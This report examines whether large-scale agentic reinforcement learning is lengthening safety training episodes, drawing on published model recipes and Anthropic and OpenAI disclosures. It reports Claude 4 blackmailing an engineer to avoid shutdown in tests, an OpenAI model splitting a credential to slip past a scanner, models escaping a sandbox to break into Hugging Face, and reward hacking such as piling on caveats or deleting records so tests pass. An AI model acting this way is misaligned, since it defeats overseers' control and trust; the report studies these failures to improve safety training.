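# Is large-scale agentic reinforcement learning making safety training episodes longer?

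## What a safety training episode is and why it used to be short

A large language model first learns to predict text, then gets further training that shapes how it answers and acts. Some of this later training is for safety, and teaches the model to refuse help with a crime, be honest about its own work, or stay within the limits a user has set. For years, safety training consisted mostly of short chats. Meanwhile, training for skill has moved into simulated workplaces, where a model edits files, runs commands and browses websites, sometimes for hundreds of actions, before it receives a score. The question is whether safety training has grown longer too.

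Large-scale agentic reinforcement learning is making safety training episodes longer in some senses, but outsiders mostly cannot measure by how much. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic added tools to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes training a model to remember its instructions over long runs. Neither account gives a number of steps, and developers generally publish little about episode length. The word "longer" is also ambiguous, because one of the changes it is used to describe adds almost no length.

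In this report, an episode is one training attempt, from the starting input to the scoring of the model's behaviour. A capability episode rewards the model for finishing a task, such as making a program pass its tests. A safety episode rewards the model for behaving safely or honestly, or gives it a safe or honest answer to copy.

### From one reply to hundreds of actions

The older training methods fixed the shape of the safety episode. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning: people wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt,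 and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the reward model r learns by lowering

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over all the pairs, where σ converts a number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. With the reward model in place, the main model receives a prompt, writes one reply and collects a score, and there the episode ends. The team ran 256,000 such episodes.

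Human preference is only one source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result directly, and an outcome reward is given for a correct result regardless of how the model reached it. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task many times and reinforces what the better attempts did. Barber and Denain, who surveyed people at AI labs and startups for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the model has nothing to learn from if every attempt gets the same score. This matters a good deal for safety, because a well-behaved model may do the right thing in every attempt.

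In agentic reinforcement learning, a model takes many actions between the prompt and the reward. *From Responses To Trajectories* (Rasul and Paniego, 2026) depicts this as a chain that runs from prompt to action to observation to another action, and so on until a reward. Observations are what the tools return, such as an error message or the contents of a file. The training code masks out the tools' text, so the model's weights are updated only on text the model wrote. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and results is called a trajectory, and a trajectory sampled during training or testing is called a rollout.

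Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put the difference formally. Preference training has a horizon of T = 1 and maximises E[r(a)], the expected score of a single reply a. Agentic training maximises

E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the model does there, R is the reward for doing it, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice R is often zero until the end. The model then has one number to explain a long string of decisions, and somebody has to work out which of them earned it. Researchers call this credit assignment.

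### Four measures of length

Episode length is easiest to measure in turns. A turn is one model output plus the user message or tool result that follows it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) asked people to provoke a chatbot over four turns, and most of the conversations lasted one to four. A survey of agent training, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), puts agents' runs at 10 to more than 100 turns.

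Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a finer measure of length, but correct counts for the same run can differ widely depending on which tokens are included. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) separates the tokens the model generates, the tokens the environment returns, and the total input across all calls to the model. Total input grows quickly because each call resends the whole history, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it.

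Elapsed time is a separate measure, since an agent can wait minutes for a test suite to finish without writing anything. OpenAI describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", and argues that safety evaluations should match the length of real runs. This argument about testing extends fairly naturally to training, though a model may not need practice at every length it will encounter.

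The least familiar measure, depth, is probably the most important for safety. It is how much context the model has in front of it when it makes the decision being scored. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversations averaging 14.7 turns and found that some failures emerged only after several safe steps. Depth can also differ from the other measures. For example, if someone pastes a 400-page contract into a chat and asks one question, the episode has only one turn, but the decision comes very deep in the context.

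### What kept safety data short

One reason safety training episodes used to be short is that people had to read them. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn, making about four comparisons per conversation. The paper remarks that gathering more human feedback "can be slow and expensive". It does not measure reading time, but a rough estimate is possible. The median prompt in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was 62 tokens, which takes seconds to read. A 600,000-token agent run is about 450,000 words, which would take 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and a comparison requires reading two runs. Even short text was hard to judge. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with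 their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

The models could not have processed such a long run anyway. InstructGPT's context window, the maximum text it could handle at once, was about 2,000 tokens. The team dropped prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and capped replies at the same length. A single step of a coding session today could fill the whole window.

Reward models used the same format. The harmlessness model in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* gave each reply a score. The accuracy of Anthropic's preference models was slightly higher on the first exchange of a chat and nearly constant after that. But these models were trained on dialogue, so steady accuracy over a few exchanges is weak evidence that they could judge a chain of tool calls.

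Episodes were also short because the behaviour developers were trying to teach fit in a single response. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes traditional safety training as working on single responses, teaching models to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. If a request is plainly harmful, one message gives the model all the evidence it needs, and a good refusal is all it has to produce. More turns would make training more expensive and add little else. Safety training and agentic training stayed separate enough that Zhang and colleagues, surveying over five hundred papers in 2025, put reinforcement learning for refusals outside the scope of agentic training.

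Unlike a chat, an agent also needs files, programs and websites that respond to its actions. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task. Copies of websites cost around $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack. Running these environments takes more work, because every rollout needs its own isolated copy. In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe relays one team's account of launching 512 containers (small sealed-off computing environments) at a time until the software managing them crashed.

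Some of these limits have since loosened. Longer context windows have mostly removed the second one, although very long runs still overflow, and the software around the model then has to summarise earlier steps, which is called compaction. Wolfe quotes the developers of the GLM-5.2 model, who say they switched algorithms because compaction cuts attempts at the same task into different numbers of pieces, which makes GRPO's comparisons awkward.

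Automated graders reduce how much people have to read by scoring episodes with a program, a reward model or a language model given written instructions. *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step that replaced much of the human feedback on harmlessness with feedback from a model, though still on chat replies. A language model can read 600,000 tokens in far less than the 30 hours a person would need, but it may still miss the one bad step.

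Tool environments help with cost, since developers already pay for them to train capabilities and can add safety tasks to them. They help less with quality, because a safety grader is one more thing a model can hack. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, where a model earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend, as their main worry. Training on refusals was a habit rather than a technical limit, and it is less adequate in tool environments because a model can act unsafely there in ways that no single message reveals.

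The cost of generating episodes has replaced the old limits. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates this cost at $480 per task per training run, assuming 64 attempts per task (the group size used for DeepSeek-R1), 500,000 tokens per attempt, and $15 per million tokens. Mechanize is a vendor arguing that labs should pay more for tasks, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

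### Four things "longer" can mean, and one example

A developer who claims to have lengthened its safety episodes could have done any of the following:

- built long tasks whose purpose is to test safe behaviour;
- added a safety grader to long capability episodes that it was running already;
- started episodes late, from a recorded or written history, and scored only the steps after it;
- kept its short chats and added tool definitions to them.

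In a hypothetical example, a coding agent is repairing a company's test system, and its instructions forbid it to alter the live customer database. The session lasts 300 steps. At step 40, the agent comes across the database password. At step 280, a test keeps failing because of old records in the live database. Deleting them would make the test pass, but the safe course is to stop and ask.

This example uses about 2,000 tokens per step, based on a coding set-up cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The split of 500 tokens from the model and 1,500 from the tools is an assumption made for this example. The whole session is then 600,000 tokens, of which the model writes 150,000, and about 560,000 tokens come before step 280. The short chat's size in the table is based on a different Anthropic safety dataset, in which Kutasov and colleagues had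 about 10,000 transcripts totalling 30 million tokens, or about 3,000 each.

| Design | Model generates, per attempt | Model generates, 64 attempts | History before the decision | Grader reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task built for safety | 150,000 tokens | 9.6 million | 560,000 | One database check, or up to 600,000 |
| Safety grading added to a coding episode | Nothing extra (150,000 already spent) | Nothing extra | 560,000, if the decision comes up | Up to 600,000, in every run |
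| Late-start episode, scoring step 280 only | 500 | 32,000 | 560,000 | The new step and the relevant history |
| Short chat with tool definitions | 500 | 32,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |

The purpose-built task is the most expensive, but the model can learn the most from it. At Mechanize's price, 64 attempts cost $144 if only the tokens the model writes are counted and $576 if all tokens are. Because the builder planted the temptation, a few lines of code can check whether the records are still there. A grader needs the longer reading only for subtler faults, such as a misleading final report. *Beyond Task Completion* (Sha et al., 2026) describes a method of this general type, in which an agent in a sandbox learns to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask before sensitive actions. Because the model plays the whole session itself, it can learn from what it did at step 40 as well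 as at step 280. It might learn to report the stray password straight away, for example. But the attempts will take different paths, and some will never reach the database. *TRACE* (2026) also notes, about rewards for correct answers, that a single score at the end does not identify which turns made success more or less likely. Here the harmful decision takes up 500 of 150,000 tokens, so a penalty spread over the whole run also falls on 299 other steps that may have been good.

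Adding a safety grader to ordinary coding episodes requires no extra runs, and the situations it grades are ones the model actually gets into. But the grader has more work to do. It has no planted trap to check, so it must search every run for problems that usually aren't there. If a decision like the one at step 280 came up in one session out of 50 (again, an invented rate), the model would write 7.5 million tokens for each useful example. The coding and safety rewards can also conflict. An agent that deletes the records passes its test, and what it learns depends on how heavily the developer weighs the deletion against the pass.

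Starting an episode late in a task lets training reach the later steps without running through the earlier ones. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) use this approach against attacks that spread a harmful job over several innocent-looking requests. They ran an agent through the requests, cut the record just before its response to the last one, and discarded the cases in which the harm had already happened. They then paired each remaining history with a checked, safe next action. Their training changed a small add-on that feeds a safety signal into a frozen model, so the study illustrates the design but doesn't show how training on the same data would affect the model's own weights.

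In the database example, a late start cuts the generated text by a factor of 300 and ties the score to the decision that matters. The model still has to process 560,000 tokens of history, though all 64 attempts can share that work. It cannot learn how to avoid ending up in that situation, because step 40 is already fixed. If another model wrote the history, the situation may also be one that this model would never have got into. Anthropic's 2022 work already used a short version of this design, in which a prompt could contain a few earlier exchanges and only the new reply earned a score.

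The easiest change is to add tool definitions to an ordinary chat, which adds some tokens but hardly changes the episode on the other three measures. Kutasov and colleagues left the users' requests as they were and listed tools that didn't help with them. They also varied the system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Training on these chats still substantially reduced misbehaviour in their tests of agents, so extra length is evidently not the only thing that can help. In the database case, the episode might be a user asking for help to get around a colleague's ban on deleting records, with a list of unused shell commands in the prompt. A model can learn from this that its usual caution still applies when tools are available, but it gets no practice at retaining an instruction it read 560,000 tokens ago. OpenAI found that its models lost this ability on long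 rollouts.

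## Episode lengths in published training recipes

The best public record of episode length is the technical reports that companies often publish when they release models for anyone to download. In these reports, the gap in length between capability and safety episodes has widened. In 2022, the reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT scored one reply at a time, whether the goal was capability or safety. By 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot had built agentic reinforcement learning systems that allowed up to a million tokens per run, while the safety examples NVIDIA describes still consisted of a prompt, brief reasoning and a reply.

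That comparison is between upper limits, and typical episodes appear to be much shorter, based on the few figures that allow an estimate. The safety side of the comparison also relies heavily on NVIDIA's reports, which describe both kinds of data.

### How long capability episodes can get

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek first trains a set of specialist models, each for one domain such as mathematics or coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It adapted its training software to handle million-token sequences. The report gives no limit on turns or hours for this training. In testing, agents that write code or search the web get up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens, but the report does not state whether the same limits applied in training.

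Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents another model with a million-token window. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the engineer codepointer's walkthrough of the technical report, explains how the training handles runs of very different lengths. Each problem has a token budget, and a run that exceeds it earns a reward of −1. Training starts with the largest budget, and Moonshot then lowers it to produce versions of the model that reason less. Once a set fraction of the runs have finished, the system pauses the others and resumes them in the next round, so a few slow runs don't delay the rest.

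DeepSeek's cluster can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware can also fail. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that restarting interrupted runs from the beginning biases training toward short outputs, because short runs are more likely to finish before anything stops them. Suppose, for illustration, that every 1,000 tokens had a 0.1% chance of interruption. A 10,000-token run would finish uninterrupted 99% of the time, and a million-token run only 37% of the time. A system that restarted interrupted runs could therefore allow a million tokens and still learn mostly from short runs. To avoid this bias, DeepSeek logs each token as the model writes it and resumes from the log.

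Smaller projects can report their limits more exactly. *TRACE*, which trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to track down root causes, sets a limit of 30 turns, 2,048 generated tokens per turn and a context window of 32,768 tokens. A model that generated all 2,048 tokens on every turn would fill the window after 16 turns, even if the prompt and tool results took up no space. An episode can therefore fill the context window well before it reaches 30 turns, so citing the turn limit alone could overstate its length.

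Other reports describe a move toward longer episodes but give no usable number. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the previous GLM model learned to act as an agent through repeated self-distillation (training on its own outputs) and rewards for results. The new one uses asynchronous reinforcement learning to learn continuously from "long-horizon interactions", a phrase with no agreed number of steps. Length is even harder to count in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), because its Agent Swarm system splits a complex task into parts and works on them at the same time. If ten agents take 30 turns each, the total is 300 turns, but the work may take no longer than 30 turns by one agent.

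### Limits are not typical lengths

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on sequences of up to 524,288 tokens, but the average training record was much shorter. NVIDIA packed these sequences by joining many separate records end to end to use its hardware efficiently. According to the report, 100 packed sequences correspond to about 9,100 original records, or 91 records each. Even if every sequence was full, the average record was under 5,800 tokens.

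The same report describes 14,169 recorded runs in which an agent answers questions about videos by writing and running code. They contain 81,366 actions, or about 5.7 per run, so a run with tools can be hardly longer than a chat. These runs are recordings for the model to imitate, and runs on coding tasks are probably much longer.

Developers also deliberately reduce episode lengths. For about 3,000 software tasks in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA told the agents producing the example runs not to execute unit tests, partly to reduce tool calls and avoid large outputs. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) lists shorter completion times among the aims of its agentic training. DeepSeek applies length penalties during reinforcement learning and varies their strength by reasoning mode.

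Developers still keep raising the limit on episode length because hard tasks need longer episodes. DeepSeek trained the "Max" mode of its larger model with a longer context and weaker length penalties than the "High" mode, and Max scored 67.9% against High's 63.3% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The published numbers can show how long a developer allowed episodes to be. The distribution of lengths within that limit is mostly unpublished and could differ greatly between recipes.

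### What the safety examples contain

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes its safety data in unusual detail. NVIDIA starts with a library of prompts that includes harmful requests, jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and requests designed to provoke needless refusals. For each prompt, the team uses classifiers and existing labels to choose a type of response, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering only the harmless part of the request. The team then generates brief reasoning about what makes the prompt risky, followed by a final reply based on that reasoning. They remove replies that a content-moderation classifier flags as unsafe and train the model to imitate the rest.

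Each of these examples is a one-turn safety episode. Some concern agents and cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. During real work, an agent might open that page at step 150 and act on the hidden instruction at step 160. As NVIDIA describes the training data, the prompt contains the hidden instruction and the model responds to it immediately. This is useful for teaching the model to recognise an attack, but it gives no practice at resisting one that takes effect later.

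Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* largely reused the safety data from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a larger model in the same family. It describes adding new topics (demographic bias and dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive content) but mentions no change in the length or format of the examples.

Elsewhere in the recipe, NVIDIA removed every response under 5,000 tokens from its reasoning data to concentrate on long, multi-step reasoning, whereas the safety reasoning in the earlier model was concise by design. It also added a stage of training on software engineering before supervised fine-tuning, with 65.4 billion tokens in 256,000-token sequences. Recorded agent runs make up 10% of that mixture, and the rest is mostly code repositories and their histories. None of the mixture's listed categories is for safety, presumably because NVIDIA leaves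 the shaping of behaviour to later stages.

The post-training data for Olmo 3, an open model documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a rough idea of how many training examples concern safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused this data and reproduces the counts. One of the safety datasets, CoCoNot, teaches models when not to comply with a request. It supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million supervised examples (0.5%) and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs (1.5%). These counts don't measure episode length. A small share may also be enough, since a model may not need many examples to learn to refuse a plainly harmful request.

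The table compares episode lengths in the two kinds of training for recipes that give a length for at least one of them. "Not stated" means that the report's account of post-training does not give a length.

| Recipe | Longest capability training described | Form of the safety data | Stage | Grader or filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reinforcement learning on sequences of up to 1 million tokens; turns and time not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
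| Kimi K3, as described by codepointer | Agentic reinforcement learning with a 1-million-token context and a token budget for each problem; turns and time not given | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Supervised data of up to 512,000 tokens, plus reinforcement learning on long software tasks | One prompt, concise reasoning, one reply | Supervised fine-tuning | Content-moderation classifier |
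| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Supervised sequences of up to 524,288 tokens, packed from shorter records | Mostly reused from Nemotron 3 Ultra, with new topics | Supervised fine-tuning | Not stated |

DeepSeek may have done a great deal of safety training and left it out of the report, so its empty cells don't show that it did none. Any of these companies may also have used long safety episodes without reporting them. A technical report is a reliable guide only to the choices its developer wanted to describe. It may leave out other parts of the training, especially for safety, because a developer may not want to tell attackers what it trained against.

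The one kind of misbehaviour these recipes penalise in long runs is cheating on the task. codepointer explains that Kimi K3's training on GPU programs, which scores both correctness and speed, penalises several shortcuts, such as storing earlier inputs to make a program look faster. On web development tasks, the agent earns no reward if it fakes the finished product. Whether this counts as safety training depends partly on the definition. It rewards a form of honesty over many steps, but only where dishonesty would spoil the result. For example, an agent that read a password without permission and then built a working website would still pass.

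### How much a short example counts

Length also affects how strongly the model learns from each example. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on one token is ℓ_t = −log p(y_t), where p(y_t) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token y_t after reading everything before it. NVIDIA used two ways of averaging this loss in *Nemotron 3 Super*. The first stage of fine-tuning averages over all the output tokens in a batch:

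L_token = (sum of ℓ_t over every output token) / (number of output tokens)

The later stage takes an average within each conversation, and then averages across conversations:

L_conversation = mean over conversations of (mean of ℓ_t within the conversation)

Suppose a batch contains an agent run with 50,000 output tokens and a safety reply with 500. The safety reply accounts for about 1% of the loss under the token average and half under the conversation average. A developer using the token average can compensate by adding safety examples, but would need more of them to keep the same share as agent runs get longer.

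NVIDIA introduced the second stage because fine-tuning in a single stage had markedly worsened the model's performance on tasks with a long input and a short output. Many safety decisions in agentic work are tasks of this kind. In the database example, the safe choice is a short message after 560,000 tokens of history. It seems plausible that a recipe dominated by long outputs would weaken such decisions too, though none of these reports includes a test of this.

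Training at one length can also damage performance at another. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on 256,000-token sequences, its score on the million-token version of RULER, a test of using information from long texts, fell from 79.9 to 33.5. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised it to 81.0. RULER does not measure safety, but a model has to find an instruction in a long text to follow it, so a developer that trains safety only on short prompts is relying on other training stages to preserve that ability.

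The order of the stages matters too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On the benchmark SORRY-Bench, the untuned model did so 39.0% of the time. For the "Instruct" version, which answers without extended reasoning, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% after preference training and reinforcement learning. On another benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.8% by the end. The "Think" version, which reasons at length first, finished higher on both, at 7.6% and 15.3%.

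Most of the improvement had therefore appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages reversed some of it. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both versions. The released models' data differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage. The comparisons also don't show what long agentic training would do. They are still a reason to recheck safety after the last stage, especially in recipes that put their safety data at the start and their longest episodes near the end.

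### What merging the stages changes

One response to this problem is to train the model on all tasks together. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model learned from both real and synthetic environments. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training on several environments, each for a different capability, in a single run. If a developer put its alignment tasks in the same stage as its coding tasks, safety training might seem to become agentic as a result.

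It wouldn't, at least not automatically. A merged stage maximises something like

J = Σ_k w_k E[ R_k(τ_k) ]

where k is a kind of task, w_k is its weight, τ_k is a rollout on a task of that kind, and R_k is the grader for it. For refusals, τ_k is one reply and R_k judges that reply. For coding, τ_k might be 300 steps and R_k might be a set of software tests. Adding the two scores together makes neither episode longer, and the refusal grader never reads the coding run.

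Merging training stages changes the order of learning. When the stages are separate, the last one can overwrite what the earlier ones taught. *Nemotron 3 Super* starts with tasks that have checkable answers, moves to software engineering, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* seems to reverse this order, with several stages of tool and software training after the human feedback stage. One of these later stages raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from about 48 to 56. In a merged stage, the model trains on refusal tasks alongside the others throughout, so if it starts to lose its ability to refuse, those tasks can correct it before training ends.

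A merged stage would produce long safety episodes only if the developer also graded the coding runs for safety, with a reward of R_coding(τ) + λR_safety(τ), where λ sets how much safety counts. DeepSeek already has a grader that could be adapted for this. For tasks without a simple right answer, the model itself scores trajectories against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge as well as to act. DeepSeek doesn't say whether any of the criteria concern safety. The grader would also need to assess the agent's actions as well as its final output. In *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), each research task is one long episode, but the judge evaluates the finished report. Adding a safety criterion would do little to catch unsafe actions that the agent didn't mention there.

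Some developers have already moved on from merging tasks in one reinforcement learning stage. *DeepSeek-V4* replaced the mixed stage of its predecessor with on-policy distillation, which combines more than ten specialist models into one. The final model, or student, generates its own runs, and the specialists act as teachers. Training then minimises

Σ_i w_i D_KL( π_student ‖ π_i )

where π_i is teacher i, w_i is its weight, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super use versions of the same method.

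This makes the choice of teacher matter a lot. DeepSeek aims for the student to learn from whichever specialist fits the task, such as the coding specialist during coding. For Kimi K3, codepointer lists nine teachers, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, with none specifically for safety. If the coding teacher would delete the customer records at step 280, the student will learn that deleting them is normal, however well the general teacher handles refusals in a chat. A developer could get long safety episodes without building new environments by having a safety-trained teacher also score the student's long coding runs. That would work only if this teacher still behaved safely 560,000 tokens into a task, and neither *DeepSeek-V4* nor codepointer describes anyone trying it.

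## What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their safety training

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their full training recipes private, but in 2026 both explained parts of their safety training, usually after a model had misbehaved. By their accounts, safety training is moving from chat to tasks with tools. OpenAI trains a model to remember instructions on long runs and is adding alignment graders to its ordinary reinforcement learning. Anthropic makes some existing tasks impossible and rewards the model for stopping. Outsiders still have to infer the length of the episodes from the kind of task.

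### Claude's safety data after the blackmail tests

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues examined why Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family of the year before, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown in tests built on fictional scenarios. They considered three possible causes: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, capability training had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, since nearly all of the harmlessness environments had been chats without tools.

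Fixing a gap in coverage requires training episodes that are more varied, but not necessarily longer. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on synthetic scenarios resembling the tests, in which the model has a strong goal and a chance to reach it unethically. These scenarios put the model in the agent's position, as a long task built for safety would, but the transcripts in the team's related experiments were short. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike the training scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

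From Opus 4.5 onward, Anthropic relied on broader material. It used documents about Claude's constitution (the company's written account of the values it wants the model to have), stories about AIs that behave well, and chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma. The documents and stories resemble long episodes even less than chats do, because the model only learns to predict their text and nothing scores its behaviour. Anthropic came closest to agentic training when it listed tools in the harmlessness chats, but the model didn't use them and every conversation still included a user.

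Up to this point, Anthropic had made its safety data much more diverse but barely longer. Kutasov and colleagues doubt that the older data will be enough in future. They argue that capability environments are growing quickly in number and variety, and that developers can't assume standard harmlessness data will keep generalising as well as it did.

### Training a model to remember its instructions

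In July, OpenAI gave the most direct public account of safety training for long runs. It had paused access to an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, after the model worked around several restrictions. While fixing this, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. It trained the model to remember them better and reported that the new version "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

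Even a small chance of losing track of an instruction at each step adds up over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance was 0.1%. After 300 steps, a model would still be following the instruction 74% of the time, and after 3,000 steps only 5% of the time. Halving the rate would double the number of steps the model could take at the same reliability. OpenAI's wording fits this kind of improvement, in which the failure happens later but isn't eliminated.

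The wording describes how long the trained model behaved well, not how long its training episodes were. OpenAI could have run whole sessions and checked at the end whether the model still obeyed an early instruction, or added that check to coding runs it was already doing. It could also have started episodes from a long recorded history and scored only the next few steps, which would take far less compute. Only a short chat seems unlikely, because the model would have little opportunity to stop following an early instruction.

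OpenAI doesn't describe the training data or give an effect size. It made several changes before restoring access, including adding a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. Because the replay tested the safeguards, it doesn't show how much less often the retrained model attempted bad actions.

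Better memory would also fix only some failures. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get past the scanner, so it hadn't forgotten the restriction. In the database example, memory training would help an agent that has forgotten the ban on altering customer records by step 280, but it would do little for one that remembers the ban and deletes the records anyway.

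### Adding alignment graders to ordinary tasks

OpenAI's next disclosure followed a more serious failure in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI set out a plan to integrate "alignment reward models" across its reinforcement learning workflows. These graders check for unsafe behaviour in any task, and OpenAI aims to keep them active in every environment and stage of training.

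This plan adds safety grading to capability episodes, which can turn a 300-step coding run into a 300-step safety episode. Of the changes the two companies describe, this one could lengthen safety episodes the most. The effect depends on how much of the run the grader reads, which OpenAI doesn't specify. OpenAI presents the plan as wider coverage for techniques it already had, so it was probably training on some such episodes before August.

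Another open question is how heavily a safety penalty should count against success at the task. Suppose that cheating always earns the full task reward of 1, and that honest work succeeds with probability p. The alignment grader catches cheating with probability q and then subtracts a penalty λ. On average, cheating pays 1 − qλ and honest work pays p, so honest work pays better when

λ > (1 − p) / q

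If honest work succeeds 80% of the time and the grader catches half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 0.4. If the task is impossible, the penalty has to exceed 2, five times as much. A penalty that works on ordinary tasks can therefore be much too weak on the hardest ones. Very hard cybersecurity problems were central to the Hugging Face incident.

The plan also includes severity thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Depending on the severity, OpenAI would contain the problem at once, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. The plan extends alignment testing to models used only as teachers for distillation, which could otherwise pass unsafe behaviour to student models.

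*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, explains how Anthropic has also tried to stop its long capability tasks from rewarding misbehaviour. The company had found that flawed environments, where a model can cheat or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

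Repairing a coding task doesn't add a safety episode of any length, but it changes what the long episodes teach. A task that rewards a faked test result trains the model to be dishonest, and short chats that show good behavior then have to counteract that training.

Anthropic's experience also suggests a risk in OpenAI's plan. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A safety grader that runs across all of a developer's tasks gives the model many more chances to find such tricks.

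### Rewarding the model for stopping

An impossible task teaches cheating if cheating is the only way to earn the reward, but it can teach restraint if the reward is different. Anthropic described alignment training environments that teach restraint this way in a September assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic takes an existing capability task and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible. The model earns the reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the database example, the developer could make the test impossible to pass while the old customer records exist, and reward the agent for leaving them alone and giving up on the test.

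Of the four designs, this is closest to a long task built for safety, and it avoids much of the usual expense because the environment already exists. Anthropic doesn't say how long these episodes are, but their length presumably depends on where the obstacle appears. An agent that is blocked at step 3 can finish almost at once, while the database agent has already taken 280 steps when it has to give up. Training may even make the episodes shorter, since a model that has learned when to give up stops sooner. Average episode length would then be a poor measure of progress, and the number of steps before the obstacle would be a better one.

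The danger is that the model learns to give up too easily. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and honest work solves 60% of the others. A model that quits every task earns a reward on 10% of them. One that tries honestly and stops when truly blocked earns a reward on 64%, and one that cheats when blocked earns it on 54%. So the solvable tasks should discourage quitting, provided there are enough of them and the model can tell a hard problem from a forbidden one. If it can't, it may learn to stop at difficulties it should have worked through.

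This worry affected the training of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of a few alignment environments, with weak evidence that they made the model lazier and very little evidence that they helped. It trained one version of the model with these environments and a second version without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, by an amount within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version.

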